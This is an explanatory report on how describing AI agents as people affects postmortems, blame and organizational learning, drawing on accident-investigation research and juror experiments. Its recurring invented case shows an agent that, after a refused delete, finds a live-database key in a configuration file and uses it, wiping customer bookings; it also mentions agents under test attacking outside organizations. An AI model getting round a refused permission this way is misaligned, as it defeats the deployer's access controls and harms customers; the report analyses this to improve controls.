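# How describing AI agents as people affects what organizations learn from agent failures

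## Agents, incidents and postmortems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling online services, and carries them out. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and deal with customers. Sometimes an agent deletes data that its owner needed, or enters someone else's computer system, and the organization running it has to explain what happened. Many of these explanations use words meant for people, such as that the agent "went rogue" or later "confessed". This is anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as attributing human-like properties, including intentions and motivations, to things that are not human. Such wording may do no harm, but it would matter a good deal if it led investigators to look less closely at the passwords, permissions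 and alarms that their own organization set up.

### How an agent acts, and what limits it

A language model on its own only produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the parts that turn this text into action. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input from the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and the results of earlier steps. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as a browser or a command line, and the inputs for it. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Agents also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act.

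In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cybersecurity agencies from five countries distinguish agents from chatbots. Generative AI produces text or images, usually for a person to use, while an agent can plan and act without human intervention. A wrong command from an agent takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's error does damage only if somebody relies on it.

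Every agent has a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which puts the agent to use and decides what it can access. One company may fill both roles.

Fernhill, an invented company that deploys AI agents, handles bookings for campsites. It has a live booking database that customers use and a test copy full of made-up bookings. An engineer asks an agent to clear old records out of the test copy. The agent's first delete command fails because its login does not allow deletion. The agent then searches the project's files, finds a key in a configuration file, and runs the command again with that key. The key is for the live database, so the command deletes every booking for the summer. Fernhill's staff find out when a family arrives at a campsite that has no record of them.

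A credential is a digital pass, such as a password or a key, and permissions are what a system lets its holder do. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe common ways that agents get both. Some people lend an agent their own login. Others give it a long-lived key, which is often the fastest way to get a trial running. Any person or program holding such a key can use it, because the system doesn't check the holder's identity, and copies often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Others run the agent on their own computer under their own account, where it has all of their access and can pass for them. Fisher and Galluzzo would prefer each agent to have its own identity, with narrow permissions that soon expire.

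A control is a safeguard that limits what an agent can do, detects what it does, or makes the damage reversible. A control failure is a control that was missing, wrongly set, bypassed or ignored when the incident happened, and Fernhill had five of them.

| Control | Purpose | What went wrong at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Give the agent only the permissions its task needs | The agent could read a file containing a powerful key |
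| Separate test and live systems | Keep test work away from real data | The live database accepted commands from the test server |
| Confirmation | Have a person approve acts that nobody can undo | The deletion ran without anyone's approval |
| Monitoring | Notice unusual activity and alert someone | The alert went to a mailbox that nobody read |
| Backups | Make the damage reversible | The newest copy was nine days old |

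When the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) announced the joint guidance, it asked for familiar controls: strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. It also advised organizations to begin with low-risk tasks. Controls become less effective with use, however. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who face a stream of approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and the confirmation step then stops very little.

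Ezell and colleagues count an event involving agents as an incident if it directly or indirectly causes harm. Aviation investigators also study near misses, and it makes sense to do the same here. In this report, an agent incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or nearly did. If Fernhill's backup had been an hour old, the same five controls would have deserved the same attention.

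### The postmortem and its blameless form

After a serious failure, software companies write a review called a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), lists the usual contents: the incident, its impact, what staff did to contain it, its root causes, and follow-up actions to prevent a repeat. Google's teams commonly write one after data loss of any kind, so Fernhill's incident would qualify.

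Google requires postmortems to be blameless. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and looks for the conditions that made the error likely. Google traces the idea to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy wrote an influential statement of it for software in 2012, which he later reposted on the blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

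Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave out details. Without those details, managers cannot see how the failure happened, so the conditions behind it remain and eventually lead someone else into a similar failure. Etsy therefore let engineers say what they did, saw and assumed without fear of reprisal. Allspaw also borrowed a distinction from the book *Behind Human Error* between a "first story", which treats human error as the cause of a failure, and a "second story", which treats the error as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization and explains why the action made sense to the person at the time.

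Only part of this applies to agents. A language model has no job to lose, so fear of dismissal cannot explain anything missing from its account, but the engineer who left the key in the configuration file could still be fired. Allspaw's argument does not settle whether blaming the agent would make that engineer more willing to talk or give everyone a comfortable reason to stop asking about the key.

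Google's second reason for blamelessness is that an organization can't "fix" people but can fix systems. Agents differ somewhat from people here too, because a developer can retrain a model. A deployer usually can't, but it can reword the agent's instructions or switch to another model. Beyond that, it has to rely on its controls.

The changes made after an incident, called corrective actions, matter more than how the postmortem reads. A corrective action is strong if it removes the hazard and weak if it asks people or models to take more care. For example, removing the agent's access to the key to live data is strong, while adding "never delete live data" to the system prompt is weak because the agent could still delete it.

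A chapter in Google's later workbook, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, illustrates the difference with a real case. Automation that wipes the disks of retired machines received an empty list. A bug made it treat the list as "no filter", and within minutes it had wiped every machine of one type worldwide. Google prints the real postmortem beside a deliberately poor one. The poor version places sole responsibility on one engineer, includes the phrase "careless ignorance", and lists only one preventive step, which is to make humans less error-prone. The proposals in the real one include preventing any single operation from affecting servers across certain boundaries. A similar fault occurred three years later, and Google credits the earlier fixes with greatly reducing the damage.

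The case supports strong corrective actions, but it is much weaker evidence about wording. Google's engineers advise against "animated language" because it distracts readers and makes colleagues feel less safe. However, they deliberately put many faults in the poor version, so readers can't tell from it whether the angry adjectives led to the weak fix.

### What it means for an organization to learn

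Fernhill could restore its backup, cancel the key and consider the matter closed, but it might not have learned anything. The usual terms for discussing how organizations learn come from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Their 1978 book, which the profile *Chris Argyris* quotes at length, defines learning as the detection and correction of error and divides it into two kinds. In single-loop learning, the organization corrects the error and keeps its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it changes those policies or objectives.

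Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, used a thermostat set to 68 degrees to explain the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. Turning the heat on when the room gets cold is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require the thermostat to question the order to keep the room at 68.

Cancelling the key at Fernhill is single-loop learning, and the company should do it. Double-loop learning would start by questioning the rule that led to the key being exposed. Perhaps Fernhill lets any team start using an agent without a review of what the agent can read, because managers wanted quick results. Changing that rule would also protect systems that were not involved in the incident. This distinction is separate from the one between strong and weak fixes, since cancelling the key is a strong fix that removes one hazard completely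 but leaves the rule unchanged.

Argyris and Schön added that a lesson must enter the organization's shared memory, or only individuals have learned it. Organizational learning is therefore a lasting change in how an organization works as a result of experience, rather than the repair of one fault.

Argyris also thought that errors become much harder to find and correct when they call basic objectives into question, or when "someone or some department is going to get in trouble". At one large newspaper, the top managers competed with each other and hoped that a new structure and a tighter financial information system would fix the problems this caused. A year later some errors had gone, but the new system had made the harder ones less visible. This is a consultant's account of a single client, and Argyris or close associates did most of the research on his models of learning, so his link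 between blame and learning needs independent support.

### One event in three wordings

Fernhill's postmortem has to describe what the agent did, and its author can choose among three kinds of wording.

- **Mechanical:** "A delete command failed for lack of permission. A second delete command, using a key from the configuration file, ran on the live database and removed all summer bookings."
- **Goal:** "The agent was trying to clear the old records. When its login did not work, it looked for another way to finish the task and used a key it found."
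- **Moral:** "The agent went rogue. It defied its limits, destroyed our customers' bookings and later confessed."

All three descriptions fit the same log. The mechanical version identifies the key and the live database that accepted it. A shorter version, "a misconfigured key allowed a deletion", would be just as true, but it would leave out the refused login and the search that followed. That omission matters because if Fernhill only moves this key, an agent that looks for other routes after a refusal may well find another one. Goal wording makes this pattern hard to miss. Moral wording adds a verdict and suggests something about the agent's character, but it adds no facts about the event.

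Anthropomorphic framing covers the second and third kinds, especially the third. The boundary is not always clear. "The agent ignored its instructions" can be a plain report that an instruction existed and the action broke it, or it can be an accusation. Freire and colleagues point out that grammar adds to the ambiguity, because an active verb such as "says" already encourages readers to see its subject as someone who means something.

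### Why goal wording can be legitimate

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reason why even careful writers should not limit themselves to mechanical wording. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player assumes that the program works as designed and predicts the move from its instructions. By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain goals and information and asking what the most rational move would be.

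Dennett (1981) sets out the method in *True Believers*. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Before the incident at Fernhill, the agent's goal was to get rid of the old records, and it had information that one login had failed and that another key was in a file. The method would have predicted that the agent would use the key. An engineer who had reasoned this way on Monday would have moved the key that day, so goal wording can help people notice a control failure.

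Dennett's defence is narrower than it may seem. He called the intentional stance "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to a system, and he kept it separate from any view about consciousness or moral standing. "Went rogue" and "confessed" imply a good deal more. Dennett applied the stance to thermostats, and even to lightning, so being able to describe an agent by its goals shows little. The description is useful when it predicts something that the mechanical account leaves out, as it does with the refused login. The stance also assumes that the system is well designed, which is an awkward assumption after a failure. Dennett advised a system's opponent to use the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance, and someone writing a postmortem has to use all three.

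Philosophers still disagree about how literally to take talk of a system's beliefs and intentions. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature, and they find no strong evidence that language models have intentions in a fuller sense. That reading fits Dennett's 1971 paper better than his 1981 one, in which he held that anything the strategy predicts reliably is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". An incident investigator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the prediction about the key is the same either way.

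Some specialists describe agents in mental terms while paying close attention to controls. Ezell and colleagues include "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request, among the causes of agent incidents, and trace them to training, scaffolding, tools and other conditions around the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo write of an agent's "opportunistic nature" in an article whose advice is almost entirely about credentials and permissions. Mental vocabulary therefore does not always lead people to overlook controls. Both texts are general guidance, though, and their writers were not explaining a failure of their own.

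### A question that can be measured

Evidence could show whether describing an AI agent as a person changes how many of their own control failures organizations find when reviewing the same incident, and how strong their corrective actions are.

Suppose two groups of investigators receive the same logs from Fernhill and a short summary of the event. The summaries differ only in their wording, which is mechanical for the first group and moral for the second. Each group writes a postmortem. A judge who has not seen the summaries counts how many of the five control failures each group found and grades each proposed fix as strong or weak. If the first group finds four failures on average and the second finds two, the moral wording has caused Fernhill to miss two findings. The judge should also check whether each group noticed that the agent searched for another key after a refusal. Otherwise,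 a postmortem that listed all five control failures but missed the agent's behaviour would get full marks.

For wording to affect what an organization learns, it would have to change whom readers blame, and that blame would have to change how widely investigators search. Accident researchers have reasons to think that naming a culprit can end a search early. A narrower search would then limit what investigators find and what they can fix. The chain could break at any step. For example, readers might blame the agent more after reading a summary written in moral terms, while investigators check the permissions exactly as they would have otherwise.

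Published postmortems cannot replace the experiment, because the companies that wrote them chose the wording. A company that has already decided to blame the agent, or that would rather not discuss the agent's permissions, may choose moral wording for that reason. Moral wording would then appear alongside a short list of control failures even if it had no effect on the search for those failures.

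## How naming a culprit can end an investigation early

Investigators can always ask "why" again after explaining an accident. Fernhill lost its bookings because the agent found a key to the live database in a configuration file. The key was there because an engineer had needed a quick way to get a trial running, and the trial was urgent because managers wanted results before the summer. Nothing in the log marks where to stop asking, so investigators have to choose, and the company is unlikely to fix any causes beyond that point.

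### Where investigators stop

Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical reason for ending the analysis. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, list three such rules from Rasmussen's work. Investigators typically stop when:

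- they lack the information to trace the causes any further;
- they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation; or
- they reach a cause that they know how to cure.

"Human error" often meets all three conditions. Investigators can rarely see what someone was thinking, everybody is familiar with mistakes, and a manager can retrain or dismiss a person within days.

Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for a cause tends to stop at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared many observers and found wide differences among them. Astronomers at the time had to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against the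 hairlines of a telescope, and firing Kinnebrook did not make that any easier.

Woods and Cook's other historical case dates from 1947, when investigators of military air crashes blamed the pilots because the aircraft were flyable and other pilots flew them successfully. Two researchers, Fitts and Jones, studied how pilots used the cockpit and found that the design of the displays and controls led them to misread instruments or operate the wrong control, especially when they were busy. Pilots often caught these mistakes in time, and a disaster usually required some other circumstance as well. Changing the cockpit improved the pilots' performance. Woods and Cook chose both cases to make a point, so the cases show that blaming a person can hide a fixable cause, but not how often this happens.

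### Human error as a conclusion or a starting point

Sidney Dekker, who studies how people work with equipment and procedures, is the best-known advocate of looking past the culprit. His paper *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) contrasts two views of human error. In the old view, human error causes most accidents. Engineers have made the system basically safe, and managers protect it from unreliable people through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. In the new view, human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. People have to create safety while pursuing conflicting goals, and their errors are systematically connected to their tools, tasks and working conditions.

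Dekker (2017) distinguishes an old view, which treats human error as the conclusion of an investigation, from a new view, which treats it as the starting point. Dekker also counts "procedural violation" and even "managerial deficiencies" as forms of the old view when they serve as the conclusion, so moving the blame from an engineer to the engineer's boss is not enough to adopt the new view.

In one of Dekker's examples, the people blamed could not be punished because they had died. In 1994 a military helicopter crashed into a hillside in Scotland and killed 29 people, including the pilots, whom the authorities found guilty of gross negligence. Dekker, relying on a newspaper report from 2000, writes that the official inquiry did not seriously examine possible technical weaknesses. Since 1994, people had reported 160 cases of computerized helicopters making control movements that nobody had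 commanded. Many of those reports must have come after the crash, so the inquiry could not have had all of them. The British government set the negligence finding aside in 2011.

Hindsight makes a culprit easier to find. Woods and Cook describe a study in which Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anesthesiologists to judge the care in a set of cases. The anesthesiologists rated the same care as substandard when the patient did badly and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. In similar experiments, warning the judges about this bias did not remove it.

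Dekker adds that investigators often compare what people did with the written rules and treat any mismatch as an explanation. After an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the official report noted that a pilot had made a computer entry without the other pilot's approval, "contrary to procedures". Dekker argues that investigators can almost always find such a mismatch, and that it also occurs on flights that land safely. The mismatch therefore explains little about why the pilot made the entry. Johan Bergström of Lund University, in a talk transcribed by Adaptive Capacity Labs, warns accident analysts against this kind of "normative language". Bergström also warns against "mechanistic reasoning", which roughly means treating an accident as the breakdown of a part.

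*A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998) calls the alternative a second story, a term Allspaw later used at Etsy. The report, which came out of a workshop on patient safety, contrasts "celebrated" medical accidents, such as an operation on the wrong leg, with areas of medicine that researchers had studied closely. The celebrated cases look easy to prevent, so people blame human error and stop investigating. The close studies found many small weaknesses and the ways staff normally work around them. A good second story therefore also explains why the same work usually goes well.

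The new view is partly a rule for how to investigate, and no single accident could refute it. An investigator who expects deeper trouble can always ask one more "why" and find some. The rule's value depends on whether investigators who follow it find more conditions they can fix and so prevent more accidents. Dekker's cases make that plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

### What investigators look for, find and fix

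In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) argue that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind. Root cause analysis, which is widely used in hospitals and industry, tends to lead investigators to definite causes, while other methods lead them to weaknesses that existed long before the accident. Hollnagel and Speziali call this the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle.

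*Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012) summarizes two studies in which Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined the principle. The first, published in 2009, compared eight investigation manuals by their accident models (assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent an accident), the kinds of factors they covered, and the steps they prescribed. In all eight models, several causes combine along paths leading to the accident, and the manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manuals' assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix. The manuals gave strong support for analysis and report writing, but weaker and more uneven support for designing, introducing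 and following up remedies.

Comparing manuals can show what investigators are supposed to look for, but not how much difference the manual makes. Cedergren and Petersen have evidence on that. They classified every sentence that described a cause in all 35 railway accident reports that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009, excluding thematic reports and reports on trams and subways.

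| Board | Reports | Formal method | Causes in staff and equipment | Causes in company and management | Causes in regulation and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Yes | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| B | 13 | Yes | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| C | 8 | No | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The board without a formal method found much the same mix of causes as the other two, so the choice of method seems to matter less than the comparison of manuals might suggest. The investigators' existing knowledge may matter more. Most of them had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers or maintenance staff, and Cedergren and Petersen think the investigators concentrated on what they understood best. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 investigators in Sweden, found that investigators also differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause.

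All three railway boards have a duty to prevent further accidents without assigning blame, but around 70% or more of the causes in their reports were close to the accident. So banning blame does not by itself make investigators look for more distant causes. The category of staff and equipment also includes broken parts, so an investigation can end at a faulty wheel as well as at a careless driver. These figures are counts of sentences and don't measure how important each cause was, and nobody knows what the right proportions would be.

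More time does not guarantee a wider search either. In 2010 a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart surgery when intensive care ran short of beds. Doctors moved the patient to another unit, where a nurse later found the patient lifeless. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the three official inquiries that followed. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages, the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. All three placed the causes close to the death in time and place, and described them as departures from a norm. Wrigstad and colleagues had thought three bodies with different purposes might well find different causes. They believe investigators choose causes rather than discover them, and other researchers might have read the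 three reports differently.

The hospital's inquiry also shows how an organization can limit its remedies before an investigation begins. The team had to identify the causes and find "a routine" that would avoid a repeat. A routine is usually a weak remedy because it works only if staff remember to follow it. The head of the department where the patient died commissioned the inquiry, and four of the five team members worked in that department.

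Weak remedies are a common response to a finding of human error. Woods and Cook list the usual ones: remove the people involved, retrain others, urge everyone to try harder, and add policies, procedures and automation. Most of these ask people to take more care, and only some kinds of automation would remove the hazard. *Learning from accident investigations* compared reports from three countries and found that about half of all recommendations concerned human factors. Those may include strong remedies, since redesigning a confusing control panel also counts as a human-factors remedy.

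Finding a cause doesn't ensure that anyone will fix it. The second Swedish study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), drew on interviews with 22 investigators from fields including health care, nuclear power, shipping and railways. Many stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those for which they could see a practical remedy, and some stopped once they had about five fixes. They also described pressures that had little to do with faulty reasoning. Hutchinson's summary of the study mentions lack of time, difficulty reaching witnesses, and managers who disliked criticism.

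These interviews give another explanation for a short list of findings. If Fernhill's postmortem covers only the agent and the key, the phrase "went rogue" could be the reason, but so could a Friday deadline or a manager who doesn't want to read about the unread mailbox. The interviews also make stopping early look more reasonable, since an inquiry has to end at some point and it makes sense to look for something the organization can change. The problem is that investigators may stop at an easy remedy, such as a reminder to staff, before they find a better one.

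### Whether the style of a report changes the remedies

*Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) describes an experiment on how the way an accident is reported affects what readers want done about it. The researchers gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real accident. A worker on a scaffold had knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. It fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, but nobody was hurt.

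The first group read the company's own report, which described a single chain of events and focused on the workers' errors. The second read a short summary and an analysis of strengths and weaknesses in the briefing, staffing, tools, surroundings and the work itself. The third read the accounts of the people involved, in their own words. Each reader proposed corrective actions. Two coders, who did not know which report had prompted each action, classified it as aimed at people or at the system. Actions aimed at people made up 28% of the proposals in the first group, 8% in the second and 5% in the third. Only the first group asked for punishment, in four proposals, one of which was "Immediate dismissal of mechanical crew".

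The difference is large, but the wording may not have caused it. The second and third reports included background facts about the accident that the company's report left out, and the researchers accept that those facts may have influenced the readers. Even in the first group, nearly three quarters of the proposals concerned the system. That category was broad enough to include changing documents and telling people about the accident, which are weak remedies. The experiment therefore can't show that a different style leads to stronger corrective actions.

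The researchers also cite an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky that comes closer to isolating the effect of words. Participants read about rising crime in an invented city. Those who saw crime described as a "beast" leaned more towards enforcement, while those who saw it described as a "virus" leaned more towards social reform. Both experiments tested people who read a finished account and suggested remedies, whereas an investigator with access to the logs could check the permissions, however the agent was described in the summary.

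### Negligence, ritual and just culture

One common objection to blameless postmortems is that they can hide negligence. Suppose Fernhill's engineer had received two warnings about leaving live keys in files and did it again to save an hour. A postmortem that assumed everyone had acted sensibly would then be wrong, and colleagues who followed the rule would have good reason to resent it.

The usual answer is a "just culture", in which an organization doesn't punish honest mistakes and encourages people to report them, but still holds people responsible for reckless or deliberate violations. Some advocates also want the response to focus on repair. *Accident Report Interpretation* describes a restorative approach, in which an organization deals with the harm and its causes and supports workers who feel responsible for an accident.

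A just culture still requires someone to decide which mistakes were honest. That person usually knows the outcome, and the anesthesiologists' ratings suggest that a bad outcome makes the same conduct look worse. The engineer's shortcut would probably seem reckless after a summer's bookings were lost, but ordinary if the backup had worked. One precaution is to have different people judge the engineer's conduct and investigate the incident, so that the investigators can finish without reaching a verdict.

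The other objection is that blamelessness can become a ritual. A company can remove names and angry adjectives from its postmortems and still end its investigations at "the operator". Woods and Cook (1999) complained in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* that health care was calling for openness while still pursuing culprits. Staff notice such contradictions. On the construction site in the 2018 experiment, workers had to complete a risk assessment form before starting a job. According to one reader's comment, both workers said that the form would count "against them" if something went wrong. They had a point, because the company's report noted that they had listed drop mats and tool lanyards on the form but used neither.

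Woods and Cook propose a test of whether an organization is serious about learning. It passes if, after a failure, its people propose changes for themselves and not only for others. Fernhill would fail this test if every corrective action in its postmortem were a request to the company that trained the model.

### What carries over to agents

Blamelessness is meant to make people speak openly and to keep investigators from stopping at whoever made the last mistake. An agent has no job to protect by staying quiet, but investigators can stop at an agent as easily as at a pilot. The helicopter crash suggests they may do so even when the culprit can't be punished.

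All three of Rasmussen's stopping rules could end the search at Fernhill's agent. The company can't examine how the developer trained the model, so its information runs out there. "The AI went rogue" is a familiar explanation. A cure seems available, since someone can add a sentence to the system prompt in minutes. Moral wording may make investigators more likely to stop there. Woods and Cook found that the search tends to end at someone who could have acted differently, and words such as "defied" present the agent that way. This inference comes from research on people, however, and investigators may not treat software the same way.

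Investigators who follow the same rules can also stop at a technical fault. "A misconfigured key" is just as familiar an explanation as a rogue AI, and an engineer can revoke the key at once. Purely mechanical wording therefore does not prevent an investigation from ending too early.

The Swedish interviews suggest that investigators tend to stop at causes they can prevent. If so, a deployer's investigators would often stop at permissions, backups and alerts, which the deployer can change, and this habit could lead to better controls. However, changing the system prompt is quicker, though it is a weaker safeguard, and investigators may stop there if they think it is enough.

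The blameless assumption needs some adjustment for agents. With engineers, it rests on what Woods and Cook call "local rationality", the idea that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals as they see the situation. With an agent, investigators should check the assumption. Dekker has to piece together what a pilot knew from scattered evidence, but a complete agent log contains the text that the model received. If that text included no instruction to stay away from other keys, using one was an effective way for Fernhill's agent to finish the task, and the instructions and permissions need work. If the system prompt included a clear instruction not to use them, the model's failure to comply is a separate finding that investigators should report to the developer. They can still use just culture's distinction between mistakes and violations, but to diagnose the problem rather than to decide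 on a punishment.

A second story about the agent would also cover the days when nothing went wrong. Perhaps it had often found another key after a refusal, and the engineers were pleased because the work got done. Fernhill would then have been relying on the same behaviour that later deleted its bookings. A standard postmortem template may have no place for this. Hollnagel and Speziali estimated that investigation methods typically lag behind new technology by 20 years or more. Many companies will be investigating agents with questions written for human mistakes or broken equipment.

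The engineer and other people around the agent have reason to be defensive. Somebody set up an alert that nobody read, and a manager may have approved the trial without a review. They all need the promise of blamelessness as much as ever.

Blaming the agent might even make these people more candid. If everyone agrees that the AI was at fault, the engineer risks little by admitting to leaving the key in the file. A blameless postmortem should offer the same safety without naming a culprit, but only if staff trust that they won't be blamed. If their company treats blamelessness as a formality, they may feel safer blaming a machine.

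Blaming the agent could make staff more candid but investigators less thorough, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose that three of Fernhill's five control failures are visible in the logs, and the other two will be discovered only if staff mention them. If the engineer is the suspect, investigators might find all three in the logs but hear nothing about the other two. If the agent is the suspect, staff might volunteer both hidden failures, but investigators might stop searching the logs after finding one. Both inquiries would list three failures, even though the choice of suspect had changed what staff disclosed and how hard investigators looked. An experiment that gives investigators only logs cannot detect the effect on candour. It would also need staff to interview and a separate count of what they disclosed.

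## Who is blamed when software is described as a person

In August 2026, after agents under test had attacked outside organizations, some critics objected to how people described the attacks. *‘Going rogue’*, a Fortune column (Ahmed, 2026), quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wrote that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Seth told the BBC that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

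Ahmed also argues that if the public believes agents act autonomously, people are held less responsible for them, which is convenient for the companies that build them. Ahmed links this to "accountability laundering", a phrase the AI researcher Kate Crawford had used earlier in the year. Crawford described a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. They could do this without calling the software a rogue, so Crawford's complaint does not depend on how the software is described.

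In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified barriers to accountability in a computerized society, including the use of computers as scapegoats and the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people have worked on a system. The more recent term "agency laundering" means using an algorithm to distance oneself from an outcome one is responsible for. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) gives Air Canada as an example of a company that tried this. The attempt failed because a civil ruling found the airline just as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

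Ahmed's claim holds only if people blame software, blame it more when someone describes it as a person, and blame the organization less as a result. Experiments have tested each of these conditions, with mixed results.

### Where mock jurors moved the blame

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each juror read two of four short stories in which generative AI contributed to harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The juror then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user who had prompted the AI system, the company that provided it, and the AI system. Next, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and the jurors divided all of the fault again among the other three.

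Of the 190 jurors who passed a reading check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Jurors did so in 37% of the answers about the lost data but in fewer than 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. One juror gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the lost data "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason in the story to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but, unlike the first, noticed a control, adding that the AI system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

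Nguyen and colleagues needed a standard for where blame should go so that they could track where it went after the AI system was ruled out. They illustrate the problem with three jurors who started with the same division of blame.

| Division of fault | Victim | User | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
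| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

One possible standard is that the company should take on all the fault that had been assigned to its AI system. Juror A followed this standard exactly, while Juror B assigned the company 8 points less than it requires. A more lenient standard is to increase the three remaining shares in proportion. Dividing each by 0.85 gives roughly 12%, 41% and 47%, which are the shares Juror B chose. Juror C met neither standard and assigned the company less fault than it had when the AI system was also assigned a share.

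Jurors blamed the AI system in 97 of their answers. By the strict standard, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 71 of them (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the lenient standard, it moved in 26 of 95 (27%). This total excludes two answers that had put all the fault on the AI system, which makes the calculation impossible. The lower figure is the better guide to whether jurors favoured the company, because the higher one includes jurors who only kept the other parties' shares of the blame in proportion. Even the lower figure may include jurors who just changed their minds, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list.

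When blame moves to the user, the result resembles what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the person closest to an automated system can absorb blame that belongs elsewhere. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who yells at the employee beside the check-in kiosk about a cancelled flight. At Fernhill, the engineer who gave the agent its task is in the same position as that employee. Elish worries that people blame the nearest human too much, while Ahmed worries that they blame humans too little, but a company could escape attention either way.

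Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people who tend to see AI as human-like blame it more. At the end, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. The fault they had assigned to the AI system correlated with these ratings at 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the data rule out a moderate or strong relationship. The test was limited for feelings because two thirds of the jurors gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. It also does not show how wording affects blame, since everyone who judged a story read the same description of the AI system.

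### Changing only the description

Wording can change how much people blame another person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about an accident with a napkin and a candle. Some participants read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money, and another team has since replicated the result. Mechanical wording can therefore also protect people from blame. For example, "a key was in the configuration file" draws less attention to the engineer than "an engineer left a key in the configuration file".

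Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a system that recommended a dangerous cure that put several people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales.

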